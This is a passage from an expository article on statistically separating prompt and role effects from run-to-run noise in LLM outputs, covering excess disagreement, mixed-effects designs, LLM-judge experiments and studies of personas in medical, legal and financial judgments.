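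Khatchadourian's own data show why this matters when comparing models. The experiments used 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions, which a model had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. GPT-OSS 20B, which ran locally, decided each alert eight times and was unanimous on 86% of them. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, decided each alert three times and was unanimous on 82%. These look like similar results, but GPT-OSS passed a harder test. With only three runs, it would have been unanimous on at least 86% of the alerts, and on about 94% if its dissent rate was the same for every alert. The gap between the models is therefore probably somewhere between 4 and 12 points. Khatchadourian recommends matching the number of runs or accounting for the difference explicitly. (There is a further complication. When the software could not read a decision, it recorded "investigate", so some of the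 agreement may come from the software.)

All these calculations assume independent runs, but runs made close together may share conditions that change later. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), a pinned version of GPT-4o judged 144 saved answers three times under each of two prompt templates, and the three verdicts on each answer under a given template were identical. But one answer that an earlier run had marked correct was now marked incorrect all three times under the same template. The three reruns could not have revealed that change on their own, because they were made in one session. The templates also made a small, repeatable difference, with one answer in each of two saved sets passing under one template and failing under the other every time.

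### Excess disagreement

Rerunning each prompt makes it possible to separate the prompt's effect from chance. *Rerun disagreement* is the share of cases whose prediction changes when the same prompt runs again. For a single case, it is the probability that two runs of that prompt differ. *Excess disagreement* is the disagreement between two prompts minus the average of their rerun disagreements. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) uses this measure to study a model that grades other models' answers.

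For yes/no answers, the excess has a simple meaning. Let p be the probability of "yes" under the first prompt and q the probability under the second. The prompts disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

disagreement between prompts = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q), so

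average rerun disagreement = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

excess disagreement = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

Suppose a model answers "yes" for a patient with probability 0.9 under the physician prompt and 0.6 under the administrator prompt. A run of one prompt disagrees with a run of the other with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 0.18 for the physician and 0.48 for the administrator, an average of 0.33. Run-to-run noise therefore accounts for 0.33 of the 0.42, and the role change adds the other 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 difference between the two probabilities.

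For this patient, the role lowers the chance of admission by 30 percentage points, and the excess is the square of that shift, 9%. It does not mean that the role changes 9% of decisions. Over a set of cases, the excess is the average of (p − q)², so the same 9% could come from a 30-point shift for every patient, or from a complete reversal for 9% of patients and no effect on the rest. Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. If the administrator role raises the chance of "yes" by 30 points for half the patients and lowers it by 30 points for the other half, the overall admission rate stays the same and the excess is still 9%. With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities.

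The excess has to be computed from pairs of distinct runs, as with pairwise agreement without replacement, because chance inflates the squared difference between the observed shares of "yes". Suppose two equivalent prompts each have a 50% chance of giving "yes" on each run, and each is run twice. The true excess is 0, but the squared difference averages 0.25.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, studied this bias in models that choose the better of two answers. Their measure of prompt dependence is proportional to the average excess over all pairs of prompts. As a control, they gave a Qwen model byte-for-byte identical prompts and treated them as different, so the true value was zero. With two calls for each combination of prompt and answer order, the uncorrected measure was 0.041. Counting only distinct pairs lowered it to −0.005. A slightly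 negative estimate is normal when the true effect is near zero, and replacing it with zero would bias the average upwards.

The correction can change which model looks more sensitive to prompts. Before correction, Feng and colleagues' Qwen3.6 judge looked more sensitive than their Gemma-3 judge (0.025 against 0.019), but after correction it looked less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018). Qwen3.6 had varied more from call to call, and the uncorrected measure included some of that variation. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items they tested but less certain for other items, because an interval that allows for the choice of items just includes zero.

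Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied the same idea to 25 judge models by having each judge an item four times, twice under each of two equivalent wordings. Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points beyond rerun noise when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when it was to decide whether a statement was factually correct. Two of their judges show how misleading the raw figures can be:

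| Judge, rating coherence | Agreement between wordings | Agreement on reruns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.8% | 100% | −33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two set-ups) | 62.8% | 63.0% | −0.2 points |

Llama's judgments differ only when the wording changes, but the DeepSeek judge's differ almost as often when the same wording is rerun. Without the reruns, the two judges would look about equally sensitive to wording.

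Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that this does not make the DeepSeek judge robust to wording, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose. Similarly, in the formula for yes/no answers, the excess cannot exceed 0.25 if p is 0.5, whatever the other prompt does, but it can reach 1 if p is 1. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement on reruns is below 90%. Excluding these noisier judges raises the average loss on coherence from 16 points to 18. Still, it seems right to treat a low excess from a very noisy model as inconclusive.

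### Why one case is rarely enough

Even ten runs under each role may be too few to tell a prompt effect from noise for one patient. Suppose nine of ten physician runs give "yes", but only four of ten administrator runs do. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this unlikely would occur if the role made no difference and the 13 "yes" answers fell at random among the 20 runs. The two-sided p-value is about 0.057, so a gap of 50 percentage points just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With three runs each, even three "yes" answers under one role and three "no" answers under the other give a p-value of 0.10.

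If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the hospital would need about 38 runs under each role for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every patient separately at the 5% level could also produce up to about 50 false alarms among 1,000 patients for whom the role makes no difference. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make each test even less likely to detect a real difference.

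The remedy is to analyse all the cases together. In a *crossed* design, every case runs under every role and every wording, several times each. With 200 patients, two roles, four wordings of the question and three runs, that is 4,800 calls. A *mixed-effects model* then divides the variation among its sources. One version for yes/no answers is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = μ + aᵢ + (β + bᵢ) · role + wₖ + cᵢₖ

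where P is the probability of "yes" for patient i under wording k, and role is 0 for the physician and 1 for the administrator. The left side is the *log-odds*, which can take any value, so the terms on the right can simply add up. They have the following meanings:

- μ is the starting level under the physician role, and aᵢ is how far patient i lies above or below it.
- β is the average effect of switching to the administrator, and bᵢ is how far the effect on patient i differs from that average.
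- wₖ is the effect of wording k on all patients, and cᵢₖ is its additional effect on patient i.

Runs vary by chance because each one is a random draw with probability P. The analyst assumes that the values of each type (aᵢ, bᵢ, wₖ and cᵢₖ) come from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve rather than every value freely.

For per-case consistency, the width of the curve for bᵢ matters more than β. If β is near zero and the curve is wide, the role has little effect on the admission rate but pushes some patients towards admission and others away from it. A model with only β would not show this. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) uses a model with both terms to study how information about a user affects a language model's answers. It estimates the average effects of the user's age, gender and race on whether an answer is correct, and lets each effect vary by question.

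A role effect that is constant in log-odds changes the probability of "yes" by different amounts for different patients. The drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier example divides the odds of "yes" by six. Dividing the odds by six would lower another patient's probability from 0.5 to 0.14, but would lower a probability of 0.999 only to 0.994.

The model also estimates the effect for each patient, pulling the estimate towards the average when that patient has few runs. This reduces false alarms but can understate the effect on a truly unusual patient. Extra runs on that patient are the best way to check.

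"You are an emergency physician" and "You are a hospital administrator" differ in their words as well as in the role they assign. If a study uses only one sentence for each role, any difference in the answers might come from a single word. By wording each role in several ways, in addition to the question, a study can measure how much the answers vary when the role stays the same but its description changes.

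To measure each source of variation separately, a study needs repeats for each one. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per question and rewording, so its estimate of the prompt's share of the variance also includes any run-to-run noise, and the paper describes it as an upper bound. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) has repeated runs but fits a model without interactions, the terms that allow an effect to vary by case. The paper points out that the leftover variation therefore contains those interactions as well as run-to-run noise, so it doesn't measure the noise alone.

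Treating the 4,800 calls as independent observations would be a worse mistake. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists this error, called *pseudoreplication*, as common in such research. Twelve more runs on the same patient give almost no information about how the role would affect other patients.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for using such statistical models more widely. In an example from *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, a set of language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. But results on the table problems varied more from question to question and were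 more consistent on each question. A user with a single table problem would therefore have better reason to expect the same result on a second run than a user with a single logic problem.

A small pilot study can help researchers decide how to divide a fixed number of calls. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses one to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then projects the error of larger designs. In one application, language models judged the safety of 141 responses. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each, without repeating any call, would reduce the standard error of the average by 49%. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would reduce it by only another 5%, and would take 120 times as many calls as the design with one prompt and one judge.

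This is a reason to skip reruns only when estimating an average. If σ² is the variance between runs, noise adds σ²/(N × V × R) to the variance of an average over N cases, V prompts and R runs. With 141 cases, that amount is small even when R is 1. For a single patient, N is 1 and the noise adds σ²/(V × R), so reruns matter a great deal. Messing also found that run-to-run noise was large for individual items, although it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

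### Seventeen runs of the same judge

Yorke's October 2026 experiment shows most clearly how these quantities differ in practice. It used requests from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests to language models, with 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics. Each case consisted of a request and two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better.

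Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions:

- **Criteria:** either Arena-Hard's own, which cover helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, or a version that puts accuracy first.
- **Output:** either reasoning followed by a verdict, or the verdict label alone.
- **Task description:** either none, or a statement that the request comes from a coding-assistance task.

All combinations give eight setups. The default is Arena-Hard's criteria with reasoning and no description. None of the setups assigns the judge a new profession, but the method would be the same for roles.

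The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and each time chose one of five labels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke converted the labels to scores from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the scores from the two orders. The sign of the average gave a win, a tie or a loss. Yorke ran the default setup three times and every other setup twice, for 17 runs, all on one day with a pinned model version at temperature zero.

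The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of cases changed outcome between two runs. The score hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 cases that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

Of the 496 cases with complete data, 131 (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. When Yorke compared just the first run of each setup, 162 cases had the same outcome throughout. The other 31 cases varied only when the nine additional runs were included, though those runs used no new instructions.

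| Setup | Cases that differ from default | Its own rerun disagreement | Excess disagreement (95% interval) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 (1.8 to 6.0) | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 (4.4 to 9.1) | −0.49 |
| Accuracy first, description | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 (5.3 to 10.7) | −0.35 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 (24.6 to 31.9) | −4.09 |
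| Label only, description | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 (20.2 to 27.1) | −3.52 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 (31.2 to 38.9) | −3.96 |
| Accuracy first, label only, description | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 (28.3 to 35.8) | −3.71 |

The excess is in percentage points. For the label-only setup, for instance, it is 41.6 minus the average of 21.2 and 5.6.

The verdict changes on more than a quarter of cases when the prompt puts accuracy first, but the reruns show that about three quarters of that figure is ordinary run-to-run disagreement. The remaining 6.7 points are a real effect that the overall score would not have revealed.

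The coding description had the smallest effect. Like a role prompt, it describes the judge's situation. The excess was 5.5 points on the mathematics requests, where the description was false, and 2.2 points on the coding requests, where it was true. The interval for the coding requests includes zero.

Yorke also divided the cases by *margin*, meaning here how far a case's score was from zero in the third default run, which did not count towards the changes:

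| Margin | Default's rerun disagreement | Average excess over the seven other setups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 points |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 points |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 points |

Reruns changed ties about eight times as often as the clearest verdicts. The prompt's effect was instead largest at a margin of 1, where reruns were much steadier than at 0, and it persisted even at the highest margin. Four of the seven setups were label-only, so these averages mostly reflect the large effect of that change. The margin also comes from a single noisy run, so some cases in the top row probably have a clear winner on most runs.

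When the default was rerun unchanged, the winner became the loser in only 2.0% of cases. Most other changes were into or out of a tie, and some of these depend on the scoring rule. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers GPT-4.1 mini in the other, the average is 0.5, which counts as a win. Counting such scores as ties lowers rerun disagreement only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Verdicts can reverse when a run is repeated unchanged, even in cases with a checkable answer. In an earlier set of runs in May, the default judge strongly preferred a program that failed all three examples in the problem statement to one that passed them all. In an unchanged repeat in August, it preferred the program that passed.

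A rate of 21.2% is high compared with the rates for other judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judge models ten times at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, mostly on close calls. Yorke suggests several reasons for the difference. The two models in the experiment have almost equal published scores, which makes close calls common, and each outcome combines two verdicts, either of which can change. The output format may matter most, since the label-only setups had rerun disagreement of 2.0% to 7.0%, within Ayyagari's range. The 21.2% is therefore a poor estimate for other tasks, but it shows that a pinned model at temperature zero can be this unstable.

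### Why the steadiest setup differed most

The label-only setups had by far the lowest rerun disagreement and by far the highest excess. Both can be true because rerun disagreement and excess measure different things. If one prompt gives "yes" with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, each prompt nearly always produces the same answer, but the two answers are opposite. Rerun disagreement is then only 2% for each prompt, while the excess is 96%.

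The most likely reason for the steadiness is that the judge writes only a label, so it has far fewer chances to diverge than a judge that reasons first. Yorke's experiment did not test this explanation.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced the disagreement between repeated calls of their Qwen3.6 judge from 35% to under 1%, but corrected prompt dependence rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Comparing single calls across prompts would have suggested that prompt dependence fell, because agreement rose from 57% to 71%.

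They explain this with a model of two prompts that favour opposite answers by the same small amount. If the scores for "yes" and "no" differ by 0.4, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1. Rerun disagreement is then 48% and the excess is only 4 percentage points. At temperature 0.1, the probability is 0.98, rerun disagreement falls to 4% and the excess rises to 93 points. The prompts' preferences are the same at both temperatures, but random sampling hides most of their effect at temperature 1.

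Some of the label-only excess comes from a difference in how consistent the answers are from run to run. If the default gives a win in 70% of runs and a tie in the rest, and the label-only setup always gives a win, the usual answer is the same in both, but the excess is still (1 − 0.7)² = 9%. Yorke deliberately counts this as part of the effect of the instructions, but it is not what most people mean by a prompt changing the decision.

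It cannot account for most of the result, though. Two default runs disagree with each other 21.2% of the time, and a setup that always gave the default's most frequent outcome would disagree with a default run no more often than that. The label-only setup disagreed 41.6% of the time. Yorke also reports the difference between these figures as 20.5 points, with an interval of 16.4 to 24.5. By this stricter measure, putting accuracy first still has an effect of 5.7 points, but the effect of the coding description is no longer distinguishable from zero.

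Most of the additional disagreement consists of ties. When the judge gave only a label, 31.4% of cases became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% reversed, so the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The label-only instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer, compares the two answers with it and corrects their mistakes. Without those steps, the judge may find fewer differences between two long solutions.

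Some of the label-only ties may also come from the order of the answers. If a judge is slightly biased towards whichever answer comes first, its verdicts in the two orders cancel and the case counts as a tie, even though neither verdict was a tie. Feng and colleagues show that this kind of dependence on position can push balanced votes towards ties, and their Qwen judge produced more ties at lower temperatures. Yorke has published the raw verdicts, so anyone could check, without running the model again, how many of the label-only ties arose this way. To find out whether the missing reasoning or the missing instructions made the difference, someone would need to run a new experiment that removes one and keeps the other.

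## When a role should change the answer and when it should not

Enough reruns can show that a role changes a model's predictions by more than chance, but not whether the change is a fault. An emergency physician and a hospital administrator may have good reasons to disagree about whether to admit a patient, but not about whether the patient has a fever. Research on roles and personas often groups together several prompt changes that should meet different standards.

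### Five changes to a prompt

Rewording a question should not change the answer, because it changes neither the facts nor what the user wants to know. But it can be hard to tell whether two phrasings mean the same thing. "92% of clients stayed" and "8% of clients left" give the same figure, but someone who chooses the second may be hinting that 8% is a lot. If the decision is supposed to rest on the figure, the hint should not affect the decision. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes a case study in which models evaluated the same investment data differently when it was framed positively or negatively, especially data on client retention and drawdowns (falls from a fund's peak value).

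*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes three requirements for how a role should affect a model's performance. Expertise in the subject of the task should never make performance worse. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. Relevant attributes, such as level of education, should change performance in the expected direction. The paper tests nine open models at temperature zero on 27 tasks with known answers. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, so at least that share of the answers changed. The measure uses the most harmful detail in each group, so a typical name or colour lowered accuracy less.

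Whether the requirement about education is appropriate depends on how the answer will be used. When a prompt tells a model that it is a person with a primary-school education and then asks about chemistry, the model should get the answer wrong if the aim is to simulate such a person, but not if someone is going to act on the answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' score rewards models that perform worse in less educated roles, which suits simulation.

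A description of the user may reasonably affect how a model explains something, and sometimes what it advises, but it should not affect the facts the model gives. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed 8,011 real chatbot conversations, one at a time, before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. They designed the questions so that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some of these areas, the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B still differed significantly between groups of users on more than half the questions. A significant difference may be only a small change in the probability of "yes", rather than a flipped answer. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the rate would probably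 be lower on ordinary questions. *The Personalization Trap* found similar shifts on tests of emotional understanding when the model had a stored profile of the user.

Sometimes the user is also the person whose case the model is assessing. If a user with chest pain asks whether to seek urgent care, and the stored profile lists their age as 70, that age is medically relevant, and a different answer for a 25-year-old could be correct. Kearney and colleagues avoided this problem by having a doctor confirm that the advice for each symptom should not depend on the user's demographic characteristics.

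Changing the people described in a case changes its facts. Strictly speaking, this makes it a new case, so a different prediction is not a flip. The answer should stay the same only if the changed detail is irrelevant to the decision. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, created 177,100 variants of Chinese criminal cases by altering details such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. For some details, they had to exclude offences to which the detail might be legally relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, should not normally affect the sentence, but it may be relevant if the charge is accepting bribes.

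Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, added gender, race and relationships to murder mysteries they had first made neutral. Relationships, especially hostile ones, disturbed the models' reasoning significantly more than race or gender did. Every model gave some answers that dismissed a detail as irrelevant after it had already influenced the conclusion. However, hostility between a suspect and a victim can be evidence of a motive, so a shift caused by hostility is harder to call an error than one caused by race.

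The effect of a role can also depend on the people in the case. In Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 models acted as jurors and made 432,000 decisions. Whether the juror and defendant had similar backgrounds affected the decisions more than any single factor, and jurors were generally harsher towards defendants with backgrounds opposite to their own. An experiment that varied only the juror or only the defendant could miss this effect.

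Finally, some roles change the task. Arguing for a client as a defence lawyer is a different task from deciding guilt as a judge, so the model's outputs should differ. Anthropic calls statements made while playing devil's advocate or another character "performative assertions", as thezvi mentions in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But if the defence lawyer asks how likely a conviction is in order to decide whether the client should accept a plea bargain, the model's estimate should match the one it would give a prosecutor, because an optimistic estimate would harm the client.

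*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested advocates' roles on 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarized each ruling as a judge, as lawyers on each side and with no role. The advocates' summaries included fewer of the ruling's facts, although in criminal cases the defence lawyer's summaries were the longest. As advocates, the models had to give arguments that supported the client and rebut the other side, while as a judge they had to give the facts followed by the legal reasoning. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of role and task, as a law firm might use them, rather than the effect of the words "defence attorney" alone.

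### Priorities and findings of fact

Some simple arithmetic shows how two roles can reach different decisions without disagreeing about the facts. Let p be the probability that a patient needs admission. Sending home a patient who needs it does harm M, and admitting a patient who does not need it does harm F. Admission is the better choice if the expected harm of sending the patient home is greater:

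p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If the physician considers a missed patient 19 times as bad as a needless admission, the probability threshold for admission is 1/20, or 5%. If the administrator considers a missed patient four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The physician should then admit a patient with a 10% chance of needing admission, and the administrator should not.

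On this view, a role is a legitimate instruction about priorities. Emergency departments accept some *over-triage*, treating patients as more urgent than they turn out to be, because reducing it would mean missing more urgent patients. A role can indicate how much over-triage the model should accept. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) similarly treats personas as signals about how to frame a task and what counts as a useful answer. In its comparisons, personas improved qualities such as expert reasoning and organization, but also led to more fabricated content or more failures to follow instructions.

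The opposing view is that the estimate p should be 10% under both roles, because it is a finding about the patient. If the administrator role raises the threshold to 20% and also lowers the estimate to 4%, the administrator's priorities count twice. Some evidence suggests that personas affect judgments of fact. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues found that personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true information from false.

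These positions are compatible when a decision can be clearly split into a probability and a threshold. OpenAI's published rules for its models include both principles, allowing developers and users to customize a model's behaviour within limits while making objectivity the default. The disagreement is about cases where the split is unclear. Whether a company's outlook is good depends partly on how much weight to give growth and how much to give debt. That can't be determined from the company's accounts, and leaving the role out of the prompt doesn't determine it either. In the Swiss study, summaries written without a role often favoured the defence more than those written in the role of defence lawyer. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the summaries without a role included favourable facts at a rate 4.7 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, compared with 1.2 points for the defence-lawyer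 role. The results varied too much between set-ups to establish a firm ranking, but they give reason not to assume that a prompt without a role is neutral.

Naming a role is also a vague way to state priorities. "You are a hospital administrator" does not specify what rate of needless admissions is acceptable, so two models may assume different rates. A hospital that knows the rate it wants can state it in the prompt.

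### Asking for two outputs

To test whether a role changes only the priorities behind the advice or also the finding of fact, researchers can ask for two separate answers in every run, a neutral reading of the evidence and advice tailored to the role or user. If the role only sets priorities, the advice may change but the neutral reading should not.

However, a steady neutral reading does not prove that the change in advice is justified. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models images unrelated to the payoffs, then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities that the risky asset was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. The two-output test would detect no distortion of the facts in this case, even though irrelevant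 images changed the decisions.

### Company filings and nine kinds of investor

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-output test to 3,575 annual and quarterly filings from large American companies in the S&P 500, covering 2013 to 2024. Twelve open models from five families read passages from each filing and gave two scores from −1 (pessimistic) to +1 (optimistic). The *evidence score* was supposed to reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude, and the instructions prohibited it from depending on the user. The *personalized score* could take the user into account.

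Each model read the filings as a neutral analyst and as nine kinds of investor, including a short seller (who profits when a share price falls), a risk manager and a long-only investor (who buys shares but never bets against them). Asaad and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Own evidence.** The role affects both the search for passages and the interpretation. Each search returns up to eight passages, so different roles may read different parts of the filing.
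- **Same evidence.** Every role reads the passages that a neutral search found, so only the interpretation can differ.
- **User profile.** The passages are again the same, but the model is a neutral analyst and the prompt attributes a similar mindset to the user. The short seller, for example, becomes a user who worries about large losses.

For each condition and each type of score, they fitted the regression

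score = αᵢ + β + error

where αᵢ is the level of filing i and β is the effect of the role or profile. Because every filing has a score under every role, β is simply the average difference between that role's score and the neutral analyst's on the same filing. Four of these effects are enough to calculate the main results. Let a be a role's effect on the evidence score when it finds its own evidence, and b its effect when the evidence is the same. Let c be the effect of the matching user profile on the evidence score, and d its effect on the personalized score. Then

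bias = |a|

retention = |b| / |a|

framing shrinkage = 1 − |c| / |b|

leakage = |c| / (|c| + |d|)

The bias also splits into the part due to the choice of evidence, the part that disappears when the mindset becomes the user's, and the remainder:

|a| = (|a| − |b|) + (|b| − |c|) + |c|

For DeepSeek-V3.1 as a short seller, the original effect (a) is −0.23. When the evidence is the same, the effect (b) is about −0.195, or 85% of a, so the choice of evidence accounts for about 0.035. Describing the mindset as the user's then reduces the size of the effect (|c|) to 0.045, so the framing accounts for about 0.15, or 77% of b.

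The main results average four roles (short seller, risk manager, long-only investor and an investor focused on environmental and social issues). These are some of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Bias | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 72% | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | 82% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.29 | 62% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 74% | 0.05 |
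| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.20 | 76% | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.02 | 58% | 0.15 |
| Average of twelve | 0.20 | 69% | 0.19 |

On average, 69% of the role's effect remained when every role read identical evidence, so most of the effect came from how the models interpreted the evidence. Larger models were not reliably more consistent across roles. The average bias of 0.20 overstates the effect of a typical role, because Asaad and colleagues chose these four roles for their strong effects. The "everyday retail investor" role, for instance, moved the evidence score by 0.11 or less in every model.

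The 69% also depends on the search. Even when the roles searched for themselves, they typically retrieved about six of the same eight passages, so the choice of evidence could make little difference. That choice might have a larger effect in a system that let each role search many documents.

Because β is an average, Asaad and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest and lowest evidence scores each filing received across the nine roles. The gap averaged 0.594 when the models found evidence separately in each role and 0.443 when the evidence was the same, on a scale with a range of 2. Some of that gap may be noise, since random variation in the nine scores would tend to widen it. The models ran at temperature zero, but the researchers did not measure how much the scores changed when the same prompt was rerun.

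### Buy or sell

*The Analyst in the Prompt* gives one detailed example, a Coca-Cola quarterly report from October 2023, but no overall rate at which recommendations flip. The example was chosen because, of all 3,575 filings, it had the largest gap between the long-only investor and the short seller. The report contained good news ($15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments) and bad news (a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009 alone).

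When both roles read the same eight passages, the long-only investor gave an evidence score of +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. One rationale emphasized the cash and the other the tax dispute. With user profiles instead of roles, the evidence scores stayed between +0.10 and +0.20 and every recommendation was to hold.

The example fails the test because the evidence score changed sign. The flip from "buy" to "sell" is not itself a failure, because the recommendation is part of the personalized output, which is allowed to vary. The example is also unusual because the choice of evidence accounted for more of the disagreement than interpretation did. The gap between the two evidence scores was 1.20 with evidence found separately for each role and 0.50 with shared evidence, so only 42% of the gap remained. Asaad and colleagues describe interpretation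 as the larger part of the disagreement on this filing, which contradicts their own figures.

### Describing the user instead of the model

Describing the mindset as the user's was the most effective change in the study. For the short seller and the matching user worried about large losses, it reduced the role's effect on the evidence score by 51% to 87%, depending on the model, with a median of 73%. Across all pairs of roles and profiles where the role's effect was at least 0.05, the median reduction was 61%. Using the same evidence for every role gave a median reduction of 32% in the corresponding comparison.

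It isn't clear how much of this reduction comes from moving the mindset from the model to the user, because the wording changed too. The short seller's prompt included an instruction about how to read the filing ("probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk"), which conflicts directly with the instruction to keep the evidence score neutral. The matching profile only described what the user cares about. A fairer comparison would include the reading instruction in both versions or in neither. The reduction did not depend on asking for two scores, since Asaad and colleagues found that the profile's effect was only 16% to 39% of the role's with or without the second one.

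Leakage is the share of the user profile's total effect on the two scores that falls on the evidence score, which is meant to be neutral. A value of 0 means that the profile affected only the personalized score, and 0.5 means that it affected both equally. Every model averaged below 0.5, from 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B. Because leakage is a share, it doesn't show how large the effect is. A profile that moves the evidence score by 0.10 and the personalized score by 0.90 has a leakage of 0.10, while one that moves both by 0.01 has a leakage of 0.5, although it moves the evidence score only a tenth as much. The size of c therefore also matters when choosing a model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect that remained in the evidence score was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion.

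The benefit was much smaller outside finance. Asaad and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 on three other kinds of text, using roles such as a clinician and a trial lawyer:

| Texts | Median role effect, same evidence | Median reduction with a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 0.14 | 80% |
| Government reports | 0.024 | 32% |
| Medical trial abstracts | 0.114 | 11% |
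| Court opinions | 0.012 | 6% |

They attribute the smaller reductions to smaller role effects, since a court opinion leaves less room for interpretation than a company's outlook. This may be right for the court opinions and government reports. It does not explain the medical texts, where the role effect was nearly as large as in finance but the user profile removed only 11% of it, and only 3% for the clinician. A hospital should therefore not assume that describing the administrator as the user will keep the administrator's priorities out of a medical finding.

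A stricter approach is to have the model produce the neutral answer before it sees irrelevant information about the user. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a system that removes this information, obtains a core answer, and then adapts the style while checking that the content stays the same. The paper's tests of Llama 3.3 70B suggest why this could work. The model's internal factual knowledge was highly stable across user identities, even though identity affected its answers. Deciding what is irrelevant is difficult, however. For the 70-year-old with chest pain, the user's age is relevant to the case and should not be removed.

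### Movement from neutral is not error

Asaad and colleagues measured how far each role moved the evidence score from the neutral analyst's. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether either score was right. If the neutral analyst is too optimistic about a company, the short seller's lower score may be closer to the truth. Any error the two scores share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

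The study compared the evidence scores with later share prices. For each role, it ranked the filings by score and compared the companies in the top and bottom fifths. Over the following year, the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by an average of 2.96 percentage points, with returns measured relative to the S&P 500. The scores therefore contained some information, but this does not show which role's reading was most accurate, because a role that lowered every score by the same amount would produce the same ranking and the same returns.

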